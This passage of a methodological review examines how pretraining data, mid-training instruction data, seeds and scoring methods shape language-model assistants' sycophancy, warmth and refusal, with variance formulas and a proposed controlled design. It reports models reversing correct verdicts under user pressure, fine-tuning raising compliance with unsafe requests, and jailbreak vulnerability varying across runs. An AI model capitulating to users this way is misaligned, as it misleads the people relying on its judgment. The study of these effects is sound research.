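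In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. It was 0.54 in the finished base model. Of the two main post-training routes, one then raised it and the other lowered it, each by about 0.15 or less. In Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose only during SFT, from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint.

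The timing of Olmo 3's rise suggests that its mid-training caused the gap of more than 0.4 between the Olmo 3 and Apertus bases, though a researcher comparing the two bases might look for the cause in their web text. The timing doesn't show whether the instruction data was responsible, because Olmo 3 added mathematics, code and reasoning traces at the same time. Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix but showed no similar rise.

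Part of Olmo 3's jump may reflect a better ability to follow a conversation rather than a stronger tendency to agree with users. Just before mid-training, the model reversed the verdict planted as its earlier answer 46% of the time even after a neutral remark, so it was barely keeping track of that answer. Its tendency to adopt an opinion stated in a single message, with no earlier verdict in place, hardly changed when the instruction data was added.

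To measure how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model gives way on, the study uses

$$I=1-\frac{\text{error using neutral answers and responses to pressure}}{\text{error using neutral answers alone}}$$

where the errors are squared and come from questions held out of the fitting. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure add nothing. In six models trained with SFT, the base scored at most 0.15 when the user stated an opposing opinion, and the model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98. The base was a much better predictor for five versions of Olmo 3 that had only reinforcement learning, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94 across all the kinds of pressure tested.

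One question in the set describes someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant, although both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. Someone comparing bases on a few such questions could easily mistake an effect of the post-training route for an effect of the base.

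The internal representation of a trait can appear much earlier than the behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 points in Olmo 3's pretraining. At each point, the researchers had the model continue stories about a character who showed the trait or its opposite. They then used the difference in activations between the two kinds of story to steer the model, as Maczan did with disclaimers.

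Steering worked for some traits very early. The direction for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Olmo 3 had a usable representation of evil or sycophantic characters long before Ai2 introduced instruction data, which happened only after 5.9 trillion tokens. A similar analysis of Apertus gave qualitatively similar results.

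Even if a direction can steer a model toward a trait, the model may not show that trait unprompted. In the Olmo 3 assistants, SFT weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness, while the effects for evil and sycophancy fell at DPO. Late material could plausibly change how readily the assistant expresses a trait it has been able to represent since early pretraining.

### The same reinforcement learning before and after mid-training

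The best-known case of one recipe affecting base models differently is in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, assigning rewards at random in some runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 in those runs, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Someone who tested only Qwen might have concluded that the recipe taught mathematics.

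Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen's performance. *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update favours whatever the model was already likely to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training leads Qwen to retrieve memorised answers, which fits the evidence that it had seen the benchmark. Others attribute the gains to Qwen's general strength, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

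*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. At the end of main pretraining, it solved 2.5% of them. Training with correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, while training with random rewards added only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5% before any reward training, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with four of eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%.

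The later checkpoint's larger gain didn't come only from producing better answers to reinforce. When Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, the later one still gained more. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively.

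Memorised benchmarks therefore can't be the whole explanation. A little mid-training can greatly change how a model responds to a recipe, but the effect is erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average result of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. A study that picked one checkpoint from each of two model families could find almost any difference between the families, depending on which checkpoints it picked.

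These experiments measured arithmetic, and no direct equivalent has been run for warmth or sycophancy. But Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning on common divisors unintentionally changed refusal, by an amount that depended on the last text each model had been trained on. So a recipe that contains nothing about a trait can still change it by different amounts in different base models.

### Remedies

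Instruction data already in the base model is part of the effect of the base model as a whole, just as the tokenizer is. Correcting for it matters only to researchers who want to know what the ordinary pretraining text contributed.

One option is to start from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2, but few developers release any. An earlier checkpoint might not help with Qwen3, since the synthetic instructions may be spread through the main corpus. Early checkpoints are also weaker and harder to compare. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a model's scores in the middle of pretraining depend heavily on the learning rate at that point.

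Researchers could instead give every base model the same extra stage of pretraining, on ordinary web text with no instructions, before the shared recipe. Lu and colleagues' order experiment suggests that this could remove the effect of a short earlier stage. It would probably do less to remove the effects of instruction data mixed in throughout pretraining, which Feng and colleagues found could persist through two later rounds of training.

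The common stage would have to be large. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 1% of the original training is 360 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would take about as much computation as the whole pretraining of Luo and colleagues' best model, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That pretraining cost less than $6,900 in computing. The cost for Qwen3-8B-Base would probably be higher, because an 8-billion-parameter model is less suited to the consumer graphics cards they used, but many research groups could still afford it.

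The same number of tokens would be about 6% of Olmo 3 7B's training. Researchers could therefore give both models the same amount of text or the same proportion relative to their training, and could reasonably try both. Either way, the results would apply to the modified models rather than the released ones.

The easiest check is to measure the trait in each base model before post-training, which would reveal a difference such as the one in capitulation between Olmo 3 and Apertus. But two models with the same score can respond very differently to further training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

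Matching the models after SFT doesn't solve this either, because Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies matched then and still separated during DPO. Researchers should therefore measure the trait in the base model and after every stage of post-training, and report each change along with the final score. If a gap opens only during DPO, they should look for something that made one model respond differently to DPO. Late pretraining data is a good candidate.

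Where the full training data is public, researchers can also rerun mid-training without the instruction data. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training on 100 billion tokens with and without the instruction and reasoning data. Including it raised the base model's average score on capability benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. Putting both versions through the same post-training and measuring warmth, sycophancy and refusal at each stage would show how much of the finished assistant's character came from that data.

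## Repeated training runs and repeated measurements

Two assistants can differ in warmth or sycophancy by chance, because pretraining, post-training and measurement each add random variation. Repeating a step averages out the variation from that step and later ones, but not from earlier ones. Researchers often repeat the measurement and sometimes the post-training, but they rarely repeat the pretraining, even though that is the step they want to draw a conclusion about.

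### Pretraining runs that differ only in their seed

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on identical data, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. In the synthetic geometry task, the models read statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a number, so a model had to infer the map from the statements.

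Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 0.30 or more. Picking models with low pretraining loss would barely have helped find them, since only two of the 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

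Yang and Park compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds by fine-tuning 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, with the examples in a different order each time. The pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance in accuracy. It explained 90% in a set of seven models chosen to cover the whole range of scores, but choosing models this way increases the variation between them, so 74% is the better estimate.

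If differences between pretraining runs account for 74% of the variance in a score, adding fine-tuning seeds to a single pretraining run would cut the score's standard error by at most 14%. Using two pretraining runs with one fine-tuning seed each would cut it by 29%.

Good seeds did well because of their particular combination of initial weights and data order. Yang and Park paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data order from every run. A run's score didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. Giving two models the same initial weights, as Altıntaş and colleagues did in their tokenizer experiments, therefore doesn't remove this source of variation.

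The cause seems to be how a model represents the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to match a good one's internal activations, and continued this during fine-tuning, the poor model's accuracy rose to about 0.28. Training it to match the good model's outputs instead left its accuracy at 0.07. So testing how a base model behaves before post-training may not reveal this kind of difference between runs.

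It's unclear how much a geometry task can tell us about character, but the seed mattered most for questions that the fine-tuning examples left open. On new questions of the kind they had practised, with all four cities in the same group, most models did well, with a median accuracy of 0.89. If character works the same way, random variation in pretraining would have little effect on a tone that every training reply demonstrates, and more effect on something the recipe hardly covers, such as how the assistant reacts when a user objects to a correct answer.

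Yang and Park found a similar spread in Pythia, an open model family pretrained on real text, which has ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people and tested whether the models could combine two facts: the city where someone lives and the country that city is in. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. If each set of ten scores is roughly normal, these ranges imply standard deviations of about 4 and 8 percentage points. Each run had only one fine-tuning seed, so some of the spread may come from fine-tuning.

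These are all tests of ability, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal rates under identical post-training also varied with the pretraining run as well as the pretraining data.

### Post-training seeds

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data also gives two different assistants. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. The widest spread across seeds was 0.73 to 0.82, for Llama after four epochs on Dolly.

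Some of that range is probably sampling noise. The scores seem to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output partly random. With 440 requests and an average score near 0.78, this randomness can produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Five scores with that standard deviation would typically span less than 5 points, so the training seed probably contributed to the 9-point range. But this was the widest of many ranges, and a typical one would be narrower.

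Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination they tried, an effect large enough to be clear despite the noise. Smaller effects were not always clear. For example, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

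Repeating post-training on small models costs little. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, an independent replication of the recipe in *Open Character Training*, completed 47 runs on Llama 3.1 8B for about $50. Pretraining a model of similar size, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, costs far more. Studies are therefore likely to use many post-training seeds but only one pretraining run, which can make them look more precise than they are.

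### How the errors combine

Suppose researchers want the average warmth of assistants built on a given kind of base model. They use *r* pretraining runs, post-train each run with *s* seeds, and measure each resulting assistant *m* times. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{rs}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{meas}}}{rsm}$$

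where σ<sub>run</sub>, σ<sub>post</sub> and σ<sub>meas</sub> are the standard deviations due to the pretraining run, the post-training seed and the measurement. Only *r* appears under all three terms. The table assumes standard deviations of 3, 2 and 2 points on a 100-point scale.

| Design | Variance | Standard error of one base's average | Standard error of the gap between two bases |
|---|---|---|---|
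| One run, one seed, one measurement | 9 + 4 + 4 = 17 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| One run, ten seeds, ten measurements of each | 9 + 0.4 + 0.04 = 9.44 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Three runs, one seed and one measurement of each | 3 + 1.33 + 1.33 = 5.67 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The second design uses a hundred measurements of each base but is less accurate than the third, which uses three. It can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose the two bases in the second design differ by 4 points. A researcher who calculates the standard error of the gap from the spread across the ten seeds will get about 0.9, which makes the gap look like overwhelming evidence of a difference between the bases. The real standard error is 4.3, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and a common example is measuring ten leaves from one plant and treating them as ten plants.

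However, whether variation between runs counts as error depends on the conclusion being drawn. A developer choosing between two released models will build on those exact models, so it doesn't matter whether a second run of the same pretraining would have produced a colder one. The run term then drops out, and the second design is excellent, with a standard error of about 0.9 for the gap. The run term does matter to a researcher who wants to claim that one developer's corpus or pretraining method produces warmer assistants.

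Most existing comparisons have one pretraining run for each base, so the differences they find between bases include chance variation from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues trained every combination of base and dataset with three seeds. But they had only one OLMo-7B and one T5-11B, and a second OLMo-7B with different initial weights might have shown somewhat different biases. If the true average scores of different kinds of base have a standard deviation of 4 points, and pretraining runs of the same kind have a standard deviation of 3, a study with one run per base would find a standard deviation of 5 even without any other noise.

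Lu and colleagues used three seeds for SFT, DPO and evaluation, but trained each copy of their model only once on its final 500 million tokens. Their standard deviation across seeds, 0.9 points for an average difference of 8.2 points in how much refusal fell, therefore excludes chance variation from training on those tokens. To check whether repeating the safety text mattered, they also trained a copy on a single pass through it, 219 million tokens. In that experiment, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 24.4 points in the new copy, 23.6 in the original safety copy and 32.8 in the web copy.

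The two safety copies differ by less than a point, so luck in the last stage is unlikely to explain a gap of about 9 points between the safety and web copies. But all three copies started from the same checkpoint, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of luck in the 49 billion tokens before that checkpoint. The similar result with Pythia makes that less of a worry.

σ<sub>run</sub> is hard to estimate from only a few runs. If three runs give a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 1.6 to 19 points, assuming normally distributed scores. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the interval is about 2.1 to 5.5. Model families such as Pythia, which has ten public runs, could therefore give a much better estimate for a given trait than a new study with three runs, though the estimate may not apply to larger models.

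### When the scoring method changes the ranking

Repeating a measurement helps only if the score reflects the trait. Lu and colleagues tested their six copies for sycophancy with questions on language research, philosophy and politics, and scored the tests in three ways. They compared the raw probabilities of the possible answers, did the same inside a chat template, and let the model write a reply in chat. The ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method.

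A team that used only one of these methods would have had a ranking to report, and might have explained it by safety text or mathematics. Tests of personality and values were no more informative, because the differences between the copies had no consistent direction. Lu and colleagues left both sets of results out of their main claims.

The models may have been too weak for the questions. After SFT and DPO, the web and safety copies scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions. A model that can't connect an answer letter to the answer beside it may still prefer certain letters, and that preference would count as an opinion in a probability-based score. Questionnaires such as TRAIT can test base models this way, and base models are probably the most likely to have this problem.

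Refusal results were much more robust to the choice of scoring method. Lu and colleagues compared their phrase matching with WildGuard, a trained classifier that judges the meaning of a reply. Across five sets of requests, the safety copy kept 9.3 points more refusal than the web copy by phrase matching and 8.2 by WildGuard. The two methods differed by at most 1.7 points on any set. A refusal is fairly easy to recognise in a reply, whereas recognising sycophancy requires knowing what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no view.

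Even a robust refusal score can leave out how harmful a model's answers are when it doesn't refuse. Fraser and colleagues also measured the toxicity of the text their models wrote when fulfilling hate-speech requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic, on average and at the extreme. Llama fulfilled more requests overall as training went on, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less. How similar the two models look would therefore depend on which measure of harmfulness is used.

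### Wording, sampling and setting

Researchers can reduce sampling noise by collecting more replies, but more replies to the same prompt don't show whether the result depends on its wording. Let σ<sub>word</sub> be the standard deviation, across possible wordings, of the gap between two assistants. Testing with *w* different wordings adds σ²<sub>word</sub>/*w* to the variance of the measured gap, however many times each one is used. If σ<sub>word</sub> is 4 points, a thousand replies to one prompt still leave a standard error of 4 points from wording, while one reply to each of a thousand differently worded prompts would nearly remove it. A wording that makes both assistants equally warmer doesn't change the gap.

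Fraser and colleagues list safety benchmarks run at temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, and cite evidence that system prompts, templates and rephrasing change the scores. They also tested the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the models they started from, so researchers can't assume that measurement noise stays the same throughout post-training.

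The setting of a test can affect the result as much as its wording does. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested assistants trained with the recipe in *Open Character Training* in a loop where they used software tools. The personas showed up less clearly there than in ordinary chat, although the weights were the same. One commenter suggested that the loop might not be the only cause, because the test involved writing emails and the model may suppress its character in the body of an email. If one base keeps its character in other settings better than another does, a comparison confined to chat will miss the difference.

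### Errors made by the judge

Researchers often use another language model to judge warmth or sycophancy, and its errors can hide a difference between assistants or create one. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of warm replies as warm and wrongly labels 5% of the others as warm. If assistant A is warm in 60% of its replies and assistant B in 50%, the judge will label 56% of A's replies and 47.5% of B's as warm. The gap shrinks slightly, from 10 points to 8.5.

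Judge errors are more serious when the judge detects warmth more reliably in one assistant's style than in the other's. Suppose both assistants are warm in 60% of their replies, but the judge labels only 75% of B's warm replies as warm, perhaps because B expresses warmth through practical help instead of sympathetic phrases. The judge will report 56% for A and 47% for B, a false gap of 9 points. More replies, seeds or pretraining runs would make the estimate of this gap more precise without removing it.

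Judges may also favour text from models like themselves. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the trait contests from *Open Character Training* to nine recent assistants, with GLM 4.5 Air as the judge. It left out every post-trained GLM model because of evidence from 2025 that language models prefer their own output. A cross-base comparison needs the same precaution if the judge shares a base with one of the assistants. The usual remedy is to have people label some of the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, then calculate the judge's error rates separately for each assistant. An overall agreement figure can hide the kind of imbalance in the example. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used, for instance, had agreed well with human labels in earlier tests (Cohen's kappa was about 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't show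 that it was equally accurate for Llama and Mistral.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in each model

Psychologists developed personality questionnaires to tell people apart. The answers can be added up because they tend to correlate. Someone who says they enjoy parties will usually also say they are talkative, so the total gives some indication of extraversion. If a model's answers don't correlate in this way, its total may not measure anything.

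Krishna and colleagues avoided such questionnaires, citing work by Sühr and colleagues (2025) in which language models tended to agree with statements regardless of content and gave answers that did not fall into the same groups as human answers.

A tendency to agree can by itself create a gap between two assistants' scores. Suppose a warmth questionnaire includes some statements a warm person would accept ("I comfort people who are upset") and some a warm person would reject ("I ignore other people's feelings").

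| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the warm statements | 70% | 60% |
| Agrees with the cold statements | 50% | 40% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points |

A agrees with both the warm and the cold statements 10 points more often, so its higher score on the warm statements comes from a tendency to agree with anything. Including both kinds of statement corrects for this tendency if it affects both equally.

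A comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that two models with the same level of a trait have the same expected score. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether answers to different questions are correlated in the same way in each model. That requires many assistants per base model, or many varied conversations with each assistant, because a single set of answers from each can't show which answers are correlated.

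Even with invariance, a model's answers may not match its behaviour. *Open Character Training* cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which assigning a persona through the prompt changed models' self-reports more than their behaviour. Under the same recipe, one base model could learn to describe itself as caring and another could learn to behave that way, so a questionnaire and a study of conversations would rank them in opposite orders.

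It is sensible to use both kinds of measure on the same assistants. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* does this for models trained to be high or low in each of the Big Five traits. It uses TRAIT, the multiple-choice questionnaire, to measure how a model describes itself, and calibrated judges to measure the traits its writing shows. If the two measures differ on which of two bases is warmer, a study should report two findings, one about self-description and one about manner.

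### How noise lowers a correlation

Random noise also makes models look less alike than they are. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured score that is not measurement noise. If two sets of scores have reliabilities ρ<sub>1</sub> and ρ<sub>2</sub>, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

This effect is called attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904. If two models rank traits identically but half the variation in each model's scores is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.5.

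Attenuation could partly explain the main result of *Open Character Training*, in which the average correlation between three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The paper reports that the standard deviation of the trait scores also increased dramatically. With more real variation and the same amount of noise, the scores became more reliable, so the correlation would have risen somewhat even if the underlying agreement between the models had stayed the same.

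How much it would have risen depends on the error in each score. Each trait appeared in about 347 contests. For a trait that wins about half its contests, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√347, or 2.7 percentage points. Near that level, one Elo point changes the chance of winning by 0.144 percentage points, so the error is

$$\frac{2.7}{0.144}\approx 19\text{ Elo points}$$

If noise explained the whole rise, the true correlation would already have been about 0.87 before training, and the reliability of the initial scores would have been 0.44/0.87, or about 0.5. Half the variance in those scores would then be noise, and the real differences between traits would have a standard deviation of only about 19 points, the same as the error. The table gives the corrected initial correlation for several possible spreads, assuming the spread was the same in all three models. The formula is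 only approximate for rank correlations.

| Standard deviation of the initial scores, noise included | Reliability | Initial correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 40 points | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 60 points | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 points | 0.96 | 0.46 |

If the spread were 60 points, most of the convergence would remain. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, a group of creative traits such as "poetic" and "playful" averaged 757 in GPT-5.1, 243 points below the neutral score of 1,000, so spreads in that model must be far above 27 points. The smaller models in *Open Character Training* may have had weaker preferences before training, but it would be surprising if those preferences were weak enough for noise to explain the whole rise.

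The 19-point figure assumes the team calculated the scores with a method that gives every contest equal weight. If the team instead updated the scores after each contest, as chess federations do after each game, recent contests would count for more. With a commonly used maximum change of 32 points per contest, the error would be about 53 points however many contests the team ran. Noise could then explain the whole rise if the initial spread was about 75 points, which is easier to believe.

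Researchers can measure reliability directly by splitting the contests at random into two halves and scoring the traits separately in each. If the halves correlate at *h*, the reliability of the full set is 2*h*/(1 + *h*), so a correlation of 0.8 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.89. Krishna and colleagues have published all their data, so anyone can do this for their models. But splitting the contests accounts only for measurement noise. If a correlation is meant to describe a kind of base model rather than one particular assistant, researchers also need to repeat the post-training and pretraining runs.

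Noise can also be mistaken for personality. Krishna and colleagues found that the traits expressed most and least were mostly the same across their nine assistants, but the ranking of the traits in between differed. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across the models averaged 9 places at the top of the list, 16 at the bottom and 22.5 in the middle. The researchers interpret the middle as where models develop distinct personalities.

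But random error would produce a similar pattern, because scores are closest together in the middle. Each model had 10,256 contests, which gives an error of about 29 points by the same calculation. If a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150, that error moves a trait in the middle by about 11 places and a trait near either end by one or two. Noise would then account for about a quarter of the variance in the middle ranks, but it can't account for traits such as "poetic", whose rank varied by 37 places.

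The correlations between these assistants ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 and averaged 0.76. The highest was between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different developers. GPT-5.1 and its predecessor GPT-4o correlated at 0.83, although Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two share a base model. "Patient" rose from 79th place in GPT-4o to 17th in GPT-5.1, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. Attenuation should lower both correlations by similar, small amounts, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 ranks traits more like Claude than like GPT-4o. If the two GPT models do share a base, later training changed these preferences enough to outweigh the base's influence.

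## What a controlled comparison would require

To isolate the effect of pretraining text on character, researchers would have to pretrain the base models themselves, change only the corpus and repeat each run several times. A well-funded group could afford this with models of about 1 billion parameters, and part of the material is already public. Researchers who can only use released models from different developers can learn which base model produces a warmer assistant, but not whether its pretraining text is the reason.

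### The base models

The base models should share an architecture, parameter count, tokenizer, number of training tokens and pretraining settings. Their corpora should differ only in the property the claim is about. To test whether kind portrayals of AI make assistants warmer, for example, the corpora should be identical except for the documents that portray AI. Comparing two general-purpose corpora could show that one produces warmer assistants, but the corpora would differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

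*Alignment Pretraining* already uses much of this design. Its four pretraining variants went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Repeating the pretraining of each variant several times and adding a second post-training recipe would nearly complete the design.

The base models should either be trained without instruction data or all go through an identical late training stage that includes it. Excluding instruction data gives a cleaner test of the effect of ordinary text. Using an identical late stage makes the models more like current ones, but its effect could vary with the corpus each model was trained on earlier.

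A controlled comparison needs repeated pretraining runs on each corpus, even if every run uses the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixed the initial weights and the order of the data. They post-trained the resulting base models and compared which harmful requests each assistant refused. Refusals correlated at 0.84 between assistants from runs with the same seed, 0.81 between those from runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between two assistants built on the same base model. Tiny variations in GPU arithmetic, which the seed doesn't control, were enough to change refusals almost as much as a new seed did.

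One training run is enough to study some questions, such as memorisation. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes memorisation studies that treat each document as a separate unit and compare documents inside and outside the training set. This design doesn't work for character, because every document changes the same weights and a finished model has only one character to measure.

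### The recipes and the tests

Researchers should use at least two recipes, each with a fixed set of training examples. One could show the traits under study in nearly every reply, and the other could consist mostly of factual answers that rarely show them. The evidence on cognitive biases and political stances suggests that pretraining may matter more under the second kind of recipe. Researchers should train each base model on each recipe at three or more learning rates, with two post-training seeds per learning rate.

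A controlled comparison would require measuring every trait in the base model and again after each stage of post-training. The measurement after DPO is especially important because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that most of the weakening of trait directions happened at that stage.

Models this small also need suitable tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. On the usual version of MMLU, where a model picks an answer letter, the models averaged 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead raised the average to 37.5% and cut the typical difference between seeds by more than half. Scoring a personality questionnaire by its full answer texts might help in the same way.

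Automatic judges need checking against human labels even when they agree with each other. By their automatic judge's labels, Chang and colleagues' assistants failed to refuse 53% of the harmful requests. An audit of those labels lowered the estimate to 28%, although the main comparison between pretraining runs held up under human labelling.

| Confound | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
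| Size and capability | Same architecture, parameter count and number of tokens | One corpus may still produce a more capable model, which is part of the effect of its text |
| Tokenizer | One tokenizer, derived from an equal mixture of the corpora | It may still suit one corpus better |
| Training dose | Several learning rates, with traits plotted against KL divergence and held-out loss | Neither measure captures every way a model can change |
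| Chat template | New markers in training, with tests in that template and in plain text | A model may recognise alternating turns from forum pages |
| Earlier instruction data | None, or an identical late stage | Web pages may contain chatbot answers |
| Hidden traits in synthetic data | A teacher that shares no base with the models | The corpus may contain text by the same teacher |
| Luck in pretraining | Several runs on each corpus | The number needed depends on the trait and the size of the model |
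| Luck in post-training | At least two seeds for each combination | Two seeds give a poor estimate of the noise for any one model |
| Measurement | Two scoring methods, varied wording and human labels for each assistant | The score may not reflect the same trait in every model |
| Interaction with the recipe | Two or more recipes | An untried recipe may give a different result |

Before looking at any trait scores, researchers should write down the main trait, the test format, the dose at which they will compare the models, the smallest gap that would matter and a rule for handling failed runs. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one of three training runs diverged in one condition. Dropping such a run after seeing the results could bias the comparison.

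When a planned check fails, researchers should report what they did about it. Chang and colleagues had planned to stop and investigate if a small trial run of their rebuilt pretraining code didn't match the original model's scores on held-out text to within 1%. The largest difference was 4.7%. They went on to the larger runs because the trial run had identical initial weights and data order to the original, and because a second trial run with the same seed differed from the first by a similar amount or more. They reported that they had not preregistered this analysis.

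### The statistical model

At a given training dose, the score of an assistant depends on its corpus *c*, its pretraining run *r*, its recipe *j* and its post-training seed *k*:

$$Y_{crjk}=\mu+C_c+U_{r(c)}+R_j+(CR)_{cj}+(UR)_{r(c)j}+\varepsilon_{crjk}$$

*C* is the effect of the corpus, *R* is the effect of the recipe, and (*CR*) is their interaction. *U* is the random effect of one pretraining run. The subscript *r*(*c*) means that runs are nested in corpora, so the first run on corpus A is not paired with the first run on corpus B. (*UR*) allows two runs on the same corpus to respond differently to a recipe, and ε covers the post-training seed and measurement noise.

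| Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Does corpus A give warmer assistants than corpus B, averaged over the recipes? | *C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub> |
| Does it do so under recipe 1? | The same difference plus (*CR*)<sub>A1</sub> − (*CR*)<sub>B1</sub> |
| Does the effect of the corpus depend on the recipe? | (*CR*) |
| Will one particular base model give a warmer assistant than another under recipe 1? | The corpus effect under recipe 1, plus the differences in *U* and (*UR*) |
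| What share of the variation comes from pretraining? | The variance of *C*, or of *C* and *U* together |

The choice in the last row can change the answer greatly. Chang and colleagues gave 75 base models the same recipe, with two post-training seeds each. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the resulting assistants failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Pretraining's share is therefore 49% if "pretraining" means the text and 81% if it means the whole base model. The corpus figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. Because the study used only one recipe, it can't give a share for the recipe or the interaction.

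To test the corpus effect, researchers have to compare it with the variation between runs on the same corpus. They can avoid pseudoreplication by first averaging each pretraining run's scores into one, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise counts a run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run.

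With one run per corpus, *C* and *U* cannot be separated. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) shows how inaccurate a substitute for repeated runs can be. With one run per configuration, its statistical model had as many coefficients as observations, so nothing was left for estimating noise. The team first inferred the noise from the spread of the effects, which suggested an error of 0.0102 in units of training loss. Repeated runs implied an error of about 0.0018 for the same effects, less than a fifth as large.

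The interaction can be easier to measure than the corpus effect. Each base model goes through both recipes, so random variation that affects both of its scores equally cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. Only (*UR*) and the post-training noise remain.

### A budget for detecting a 5-point difference

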